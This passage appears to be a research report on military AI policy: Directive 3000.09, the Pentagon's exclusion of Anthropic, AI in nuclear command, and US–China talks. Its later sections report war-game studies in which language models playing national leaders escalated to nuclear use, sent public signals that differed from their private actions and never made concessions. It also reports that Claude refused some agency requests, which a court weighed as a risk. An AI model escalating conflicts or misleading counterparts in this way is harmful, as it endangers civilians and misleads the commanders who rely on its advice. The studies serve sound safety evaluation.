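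The four states' experience with applications largely supports her argument. Turkey turned military drones into an export business. Germany is looking for a Palantir substitute and will accept 80 per cent of the capability, which gives European software companies a customer. By her account, South Korea has gone furthest in turning defence demand into a wider technology industry, because the threat from the North has kept it constantly prepared for war.

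The four countries are spending too little to develop the most advanced AI models. The first orders for Germany's three drones total about $1 billion. By Bego's count, the largest American companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. President Lee has asked for 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, to develop a leading South Korean model, according to The Jakarta Post's *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). This is the most serious attempt among the four, and the civilian budget would fund it.

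Building a model at home does not remove the need for foreign chips either. India's national AI programme relies mainly on American-designed processors, and in 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its chips. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) measure a country's independence by the share of its computing power and leading models that it controls. They compare AI to air power, where a state that buys its fighters abroad depends on the seller however many it owns. By that standard, all four countries are far from sovereign. Only South Korea has something to bargain with, since Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips that Nvidia needs.

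Dependence on foreign suppliers is riskier for some uses of AI than for others. A country that has downloaded an open Chinese or American model can keep using it after relations worsen, though it may have to trust code it cannot fully inspect. A drone's guidance module needs only a small commercial processor, which Russia still obtains despite sanctions. A cutoff would do much more harm to a targeting platform that a foreign company's staff must operate, or to a laboratory that needs new chips every two years. Defence money can therefore widen the group of countries that make capable weapons, as Bego expects, while the most advanced models stay with the United States and China.

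### What the four are responding to

Of these states, only India visibly reacts to a rival's purchases, as Pakistan does to India's. Germany's drones are meant to destroy Russian armoured vehicles, which it would need to do even if Russia had no AI. South Korea would need machines to guard its border even if North Korea's army had none. Turkish companies watch their export competitors at least as closely as they watch any enemy.

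The great powers influence all four more through the protection or exports they might withhold than through the weapons they buy. American doubts about alliances encouraged Germany and South Korea to rely on themselves, and export refusals encouraged Turkey to do the same. The four countries' investment still adds to the number of armed drones in the world, and one state's industrial policy can threaten another, as India found when Turkish-made drones crossed its border. But this investment does not fit the model of two rivals matching each other, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down would remove few of the motives for it.

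Domestic pressures explain much of the timing and form of these investments. They can also favour caution, as they did when the Bundestag set its conditions while Russia was at war two countries away. The brigade in Lithuania is due to be ready in 2027. If the drones have not qualified by then, parliament will have to choose between sending the brigade without them and relaxing its conditions.

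## The Pentagon, Anthropic and American rules on autonomous weapons

The Bundestag used its power over the budget to attach conditions to Germany's drone contracts. In the United States, the main limits on autonomous weapons come from a directive the Pentagon wrote for itself and, more recently, from the terms on which companies sell it their models. In 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive, and the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use.

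### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and test them in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

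Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials review the design, the test plans, the risk to anyone who is not a target and a preliminary legal opinion. Before fielding, they check the test results, whether trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

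A drone that a pilot locks on to a particular lorry is semi-autonomous under these rules, so it needs testing but no senior review. The same is true of a missile fired at a particular tank formation that an operator has chosen. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because naming a type of target does not count as selecting one. Most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance would therefore not need senior review, but Russia's V2U would need it twice if it works as Ukrainian intelligence describes.

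Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review if they fire only at objects, not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover software that is not itself a weapon, so it did not apply to Maven.

The directive also does not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon. A drone that hunted soldiers without an operator would be allowed if it passed both reviews and complied with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had again left the phrase about human judgment ambiguous. The vagueness has a reason, since a gun that shoots down missiles has seconds to fire and a bomber crew may have hours, but it also makes it hard for a weapon to fail the standard.

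The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, called the new version the first major policy update since then (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), but an official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". The official's description fits the text better because the central standard stayed the same. The update clarified which weapons need senior review, set up a working group to advise the reviewers and added the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020.

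### The case for revising it

The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This standard is hard to apply to software retrained as often as Ukrainian developers retrain theirs. Three senior Pentagon officials would have to approve the same drone every few weeks if every retraining counted as a substantial difference, but if none did, many small updates could turn it into a weapon they had never considered.

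On 19 May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". According to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), he cited the technology's growing capability, what adversaries could now do and the lessons of the war with Iran. He wanted rules that distinguished levels of risk, and gave the examples of clearing mines and intercepting Chinese hypersonic missiles from space. He also expected the policy to change more often than before.

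The examples are well chosen, since hardly anyone objects to a machine that finds mines or shoots down missiles. They are also among the cases the directive restricts least, because it does not apply to unarmed vehicles and already exempts some missile defences, though perhaps not interceptors in orbit. Weapons that attack people or vehicles on a crowded battlefield are the hard cases, and a system of risk levels could make the rules for them stricter or looser.

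Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the hearing, worried instead that the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, then wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the Pentagon would stop an adversary from manipulating American weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, and whether rivals might exploit such accidents to turn host countries against American bases.

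On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, as Small Wars Journal reported. No revised text had come to light by early December, though one may exist, since the Pentagon had changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter of the doctrine on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

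Lawmakers of both parties meanwhile tried to write the rules into law. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the annual defence authorization bill would codify the 2023 directive, limiting what the Pentagon could remove from it. The Senate committee's framework would also specify what human judgment requires, including a way to stop the weapon and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). That extension would have mattered in Iran, where the failures before the Minab strike happened while people were building and checking a target list.

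### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. Claude ran on classified networks, and *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

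Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeal court's opinion. In January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

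The administration also ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with the company.

The department did not apply the ban consistently. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In July the Air Force ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products, but it reversed the order a month later. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, kept using one of the company's models. In May Michael had called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and patching software flaws, "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

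Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Appeal court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | A defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Finding on the Pentagon's motive | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | Response to the refusal of a contract term |
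| Result | Designation and wider measures permanently blocked | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

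The Washington court held that the 2018 act sets a lower bar than the procurement statute, so its ruling did not contradict her reading of that statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had skipped the notice the act requires, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

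On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

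News outlets had reported no decision by early December. Until a decision is made, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts, but the wider blacklist is not in effect. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, which no court has assessed. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares when it listed on the stock exchange on 19 November.

### Who should set the limits

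The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but the public does not elect a software company's board. An aircraft manufacturer does not get to approve the targets its aircraft bomb. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator who wants firmer rules on AI, also said at the May hearing that a private company should not get to decide the rules.

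The Pentagon also argued that Claude might not be reliable in action, and this argument won in court. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had once asserted that a possible operation would breach its terms. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during a battle and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government's case had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model once it was deployed. Still, a company that trains a model shapes what it will refuse, and the next version might refuse something else.

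Officials add that rivals accept no such limits. This is mostly true of vendors. A Chinese company has little room to refuse the PLA, and DeepSeek could not enforce a refusal because its models are free to download. Whether the lack of limits puts the PLA ahead is less clear, since its own researchers have doubts about those models.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that selling them for that purpose would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The developer knows better than the buyer how a model fails, and an engineer who refuses to certify a part for a load it cannot carry is not usurping the government's authority. On surveillance,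 Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind, because agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing that AI can now assemble into a profile of almost anyone.

The law says little about autonomous weapons, so an "any lawful use" clause does little to restrict them. The directive is only Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite or waive, so a company that accepts the clause accepts whatever the Pentagon later decides. Anthropic's limits have a similar problem, because nobody outside the company can amend them or vote on them. Slotkin proposed that Congress write the rules, which would settle most of the dispute.

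The two sides also describe the limits differently. In a television interview on 20 November, Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the court's opinion lists only the two bans, and American forces used Claude for battlefield work in Iran. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which bind contractors who buy Claude like any other customer.

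### What other companies accepted

Michael told the senators in May that the department had signed agreements with "virtually all" the leading AI developers to put their models on classified networks, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He did not describe the terms. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" before Anthropic's deadline.

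OpenAI announced its agreement within about a day of Anthropic's refusal and published part of the text. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This resembles Anthropic's limit, but it depends on a policy that the Pentagon is revising, and it would protect less if the new directive required less human control. OpenAI relies more on a technical safeguard. Its models run only in data centres, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use them. Press reports in April described a Pentagon deal with Google that includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations.

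Competition between companies therefore weakened the limits faster than competition between states did. If all the leading developers had insisted on Anthropic's two bans, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without the best models. Once one rival had signed, the others stood to lose business by holding out. This is the assurance game from the worked example, with companies in place of states.

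### Whether rivalry explains the decisions

The April targeting doctrine cites rivals most clearly. It says American forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI." Hegseth's January strategy, which contained the "any lawful use" instruction, likewise held that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfectly aligned AI, which comes close to a written policy of giving up caution for speed. Michael's case for a new directive was more mixed, since it rested partly on Chinese missiles and partly on a war with Iran, which has no comparable AI.

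Competition with China does not explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic well. A military concerned only with staying ahead would be unlikely to discard one of its country's best models, especially when Slotkin put the American lead at 6 to 12 months. The Pentagon could argue that it cannot rely on a supplier that may refuse its requests, however good the product. That would justify buying from someone else, which the California court allowed, but not telling contractors to drop the company for unrelated work. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation explains that step better. If anything, military need favored keeping Claude, since units continued to use it in wartime after their leaders had declared it a danger.

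### Whether shedding rules buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) challenges the general belief behind the January strategy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the view that the national security benefit of each month of extra speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove. He accepts for the sake of argument that states are competing, but argues that deregulation would help them win only if the lead it gained lasted, rules would otherwise slow developers considerably, and the speed left the country safer overall.

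Abiri thinks all three fail. The gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear, and the safeguards would not return. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. He also argues that weaker oversight would give hostile states and terrorists better tools for disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and later leave governments with systems they cannot control.

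Defenders of speed can reply that the nine and two per cent come from rankings based on users' votes for chatbots, which are poor evidence about targeting software or drones, and that even a short lead can matter if a war begins while it lasts. The environmental evidence is also weaker than Abiri suggests. The literature review he cites finds that regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, which supports the claim that rules do little harm to it but not the claim that they speed companies up. Most of the rules he defends are also civilian ones, such as liability for developers and screening of DNA orders, so his argument does not apply directly to weapons.

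If capabilities spread quickly, a state that pauses to test can also catch up quickly, so pausing puts it at less of a disadvantage. On Slotkin's estimate, a review that delayed every American system by three months would still leave a lead of three to nine months, though the delay would harm a commander who needed a weapon in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how long reviews under Directive 3000.09 actually delay weapons. The Pentagon has not published a list of the systems it has reviewed or how long each review took, and it is revising the directive without showing that the current version has delayed any weapon.

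## Nuclear weapons: promises of human control and war games with language models

American policy is stricter on nuclear weapons than on the weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly any officials anywhere argue in public for letting a machine launch them. The disagreements are about how far software may shape a decision that a person formally makes, and whether anyone could tell if a rival broke its promise.

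### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network that detects an attack, informs the leader and carries the leader's orders to the crews. States could use AI in four parts of this network. In early warning, software could help tell a missile launch from a space rocket, a gas fire or a faulty sensor. In analysis, it could combine the warning with other signs, such as whether the other side's bombers have left their usual bases. In planning, it could match missiles to targets and draw up options, much as Maven does for conventional strikes. A government could also give software launch authority, the power to order or carry out a nuclear attack.

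Public promises focus on launch authority, but other uses of AI could influence a leader nearly as much. A president with ten minutes to decide sees a summary, a level of confidence and a short list of options. If software produced all of them, he still makes the decision himself but has almost nothing to check the advice against.

A false alarm in 1983 shows what human judgement can add to early warning. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Better software might have recognised the reflection and raised no alarm, which is a fair argument for using AI in early warning. But Petrov relied on his knowledge of how a war would probably start, which a detector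 trained only on satellite images could not draw on.

The Soviet Union also came closest to automating a launch. According to most published accounts, its Perimeter system, or "dead hand", would have acted only if Moscow had switched it on in a crisis, communications with the leadership had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Even then, a small crew in a bunker would have sent the launch orders. Because the system guaranteed retaliation even if the leaders died, they had less reason to launch on a warning alone. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless see it as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

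### Whether faster warning steadies a leader

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 to assess the warning, and an order needs 5 to reach the crews and take effect. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 4 minutes, he has 21, and can use the extra time to wait for radar to confirm what the satellites detected.

If a submarine instead fires from close by and its missile takes only 12 minutes, the missile lands before any order could take effect under the old procedure. The leader can only absorb the attack and respond with the forces that survive. With the faster software, he has 3 minutes in which he could launch. The figures are invented, but they show why the same improvement can steady one crisis, by giving the leader longer to make a decision he already faced, and rush another, by adding a hurried decision about whether to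 launch.

Reducing false alarms can also lead people to trust warning software more than they should. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but raises a serious false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a surprise attack is one in a thousand each year. Over a thousand years, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. But an officer who had served for decades without seeing an alarm would be much more likely to believe the next one.

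Some analysts also fear that AI outside the command network could help a state find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, which governments count on to survive a first strike. Others reply that decoys and similar countermeasures would defeat even very capable AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear could make states quick to use nuclear weapons whether or not it is justified. The PLA's tenders for sonar software give American planners reason to worry, though torpedo crews and submarine hunters also need such software for conventional naval war.

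### The statement by Biden and Xi

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists participants from foreign, economic, technology and security offices, but none from either country's defence ministry. China used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry.

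Six months later, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which include at least some warning, analysis and planning. China declined to endorse an international declaration containing the broader wording in Seoul in September 2024, but accepted the narrower wording in Lima two months later. Under the Lima wording, the United States or China could let software judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a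 response, as long as a person gave the order.

The presidents made their statement nine weeks before Biden left office. They did not define human control, set up inspections or sign a treaty, and the statement does not cover the other seven nuclear-armed states.

The promise of human control is as hard to verify as a limit on autonomous drones. Each side could show the other that a crew must turn launch keys by hand, but it could also add a program that turned them electronically in an emergency. Inspectors would find it even harder to tell whether a leader merely repeats what the software recommends.

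The Lima statement may hold without verification because few leaders want a general's software or a programmer's mistake to start a nuclear war in their name. A state might still cheat to make its nuclear threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation has this effect, because an opponent cannot hope that a human will back down. But the threat works only if the opponent knows about the automation, so the state would have to announce it and publicly break its promise. Secret automation would make sense mainly for a state that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

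### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, a smaller majority than the Assembly has given its resolutions on autonomous weapons. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of these systems and asks nuclear-armed states to affirm this in their published policies. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

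Washington probably objected to the resolution's scope rather than to human control, which it had already promised. The resolution presents the integration of AI throughout the command system as a danger, while the American armed forces expect AI to make warning more reliable and give the president more time. Nuclear-armed states also tend to resist General Assembly instructions about systems that only they operate, and publishing a detailed policy could reveal to an enemy which parts of the network depend on software. The sponsors can answer that the Lima formula leaves out those parts, and that mistakes in warning have come closer to causing a nuclear war than any machine with launch authority.

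A war started by a false alarm would also harm states that have no nuclear weapons, and the resolution was one of the few ways their governments could take part in the argument. It is not legally binding. The vote shows that most states want the nuclear powers to promise more than Biden and Xi did, but the two largest nuclear powers refused to do so in that form.

### Language models as national leaders

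Some researchers have tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. In an influential early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let copies of one model govern eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They ran the game with five models and three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

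GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow human preferences, gave the strangest justifications. Its stated reasoning for one full nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world." Such a model mostly continues a text in a plausible way, so the sentence may reveal little about why it picked the attack. The tuned, commercial models also escalated, which matters more for buyers because no sensible army would buy the base version.

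Payne also summarises a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Lamparth and colleagues found that models and experts agreed considerably in their overall approach and differed more in particular actions.

Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. One power had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

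In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

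| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones are aimed at the enemy's homeland. The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, so the gap between Claude's 86 per cent and GPT-5.2's 64 per cent amounts to three appearances, which chance could easily produce. The last column is even less reliable. Gemini's one all-out war was a deliberate choice, but both of GPT-5.2's came from the accident rule, which pushed already extreme choices to the top of the ladder. Payne explains this in his main text, although some of his footnotes describe the same events as the model's choice.

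The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a time limit and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since those with a time limit also differed in what was at stake.

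No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although the ladder contained eight actions that gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. Models did sometimes reduce the violence, and they chose to return to the starting line 45 times. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

The rules of the game may partly explain why most players used nuclear weapons. Every game had a winner, usually by knockout and otherwise by the balance between the two sides at the end, so a side that gave ground moved closer to defeat. Players also faced no personal danger from nuclear retaliation. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, through many crises and several lost wars, so a simulation in which most players use them is not a model of how those leaders behave.

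### Whether models limit autonomous weapons

*GT-HarmBench* includes a scenario closer to arms control. A defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on drones that kill without human confirmation or speed up their deployment, without knowing what the rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended faster deployment.

That is a single example, and the benchmark does not score weapons scenarios separately. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action that was best for both sides together in 98 per cent of all 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 in 8 per cent and Grok in 2 per cent. The average of the 15 models was 47 per cent.

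A model with a low score may still have reasoned well, since a minister who followed the high-scoring model against a rival who cheated would get the worst possible result. The scores for the assurance game, where distrust is the main obstacle to restraint, are more troubling. GPT-5.2 chose the better joint outcome in only 31 per cent of those scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 70 per cent. Adding rules or institutions to the games improved the results by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator helped most.

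Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It was restrained in Payne's open-ended games, ruthless in those with deadlines, and somewhere in between in *GT-HarmBench*. Whether AI appears hawkish or dovish depends on the supplier, the version and the wording of the question.

### What the games show about commanders with AI advice

These experiments let the model decide, whereas every published plan for nuclear command has a person decide with the model's help. People can ignore advice, and a general who has read about a model's habits may discount what it recommends. So the rates of nuclear use in the simulations do not show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war. The simulations also used models that their makers have since replaced.

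The games do reveal faults that a model used as an adviser could pass on to a commander. If the model never suggests a concession, the commander sees only some of the options. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended after President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A staff relying on software that behaved like Payne's models might have given him a full range of strikes and blockades but neither of those concessions.

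Forecasts are another example. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder that rises to 1,000. That is a respectable record, and a commander could come to rely on such an adviser. But in two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 just before GPT-5.2's side launched the strike that ended the game. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for caution over 18 turns. A leader most needs accurate predictions when an opponent abandons its past behaviour, but predictions based on that behaviour are least reliable then.

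A better test would have people make the decisions. Researchers could give experienced officers the same crisis, assign some of them at random to work with an AI adviser, and compare how often each group escalated. They could also record how often the advised officers overruled the AI. Officers in a war game know that nobody will die, but comparing the groups would show whether the advice changed their choices, which simulations with models on both sides cannot do.

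### The incident channel and the dialogue on superintelligence

The United States and China discussed AI again in 2026, this time in their trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, since the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had prepared the American side.

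Xi was then on a state visit to Washington. When it ended, each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to machines far beyond human ability. China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and said the channel was for AI incidents. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

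The presidents had also described their aims differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said China held the same position. Xi spoke of managing the rivalry between the two powers and keeping AI under human control.

Neither government explained how the channel would work. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had given no starting date and had not settled which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need laws requiring companies to report such events, and then a common threshold for sharing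 the reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks and said both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command.

It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. If that meeting counts as the exchange, both governments kept to their timetable. No separate session of officials was publicly known by early December.

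The summit did produce a new claim about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent told an interviewer on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology. He said they had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gave a more general version, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

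Bessent's version goes beyond the nuclear weapons covered by the Lima statement, but it is a weaker commitment. It calls for human involvement rather than control, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target is involved. The word "major" could also exempt a single drone that picks its own target. The understanding as he described it would allow most of what the Pentagon and the PLA are buying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how it would work.

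### Why rivals can agree on narrow measures

Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on human involvement, and events around the summit support his claim. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to rented computing power. The presidents met on 19 November, and Chinese and American officers held talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on avoiding collisions and other dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

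Neither country can overtake the other through a collision, a false warning or a runaway program, so both give up little by agreeing to prevent them. Advanced chips are different because each side expects to lose whatever the other gains from them. In the assurance game, a promise is easy to keep when the reward for breaking it is small, even if the two sides trust each other very little.

There are several Cold War precedents for such agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might look like an attack, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for warships that met at sea. Both sides kept adding warheads for years.

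Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow. America leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. He still thought the talks could help each government understand the risks and could build some confidence.

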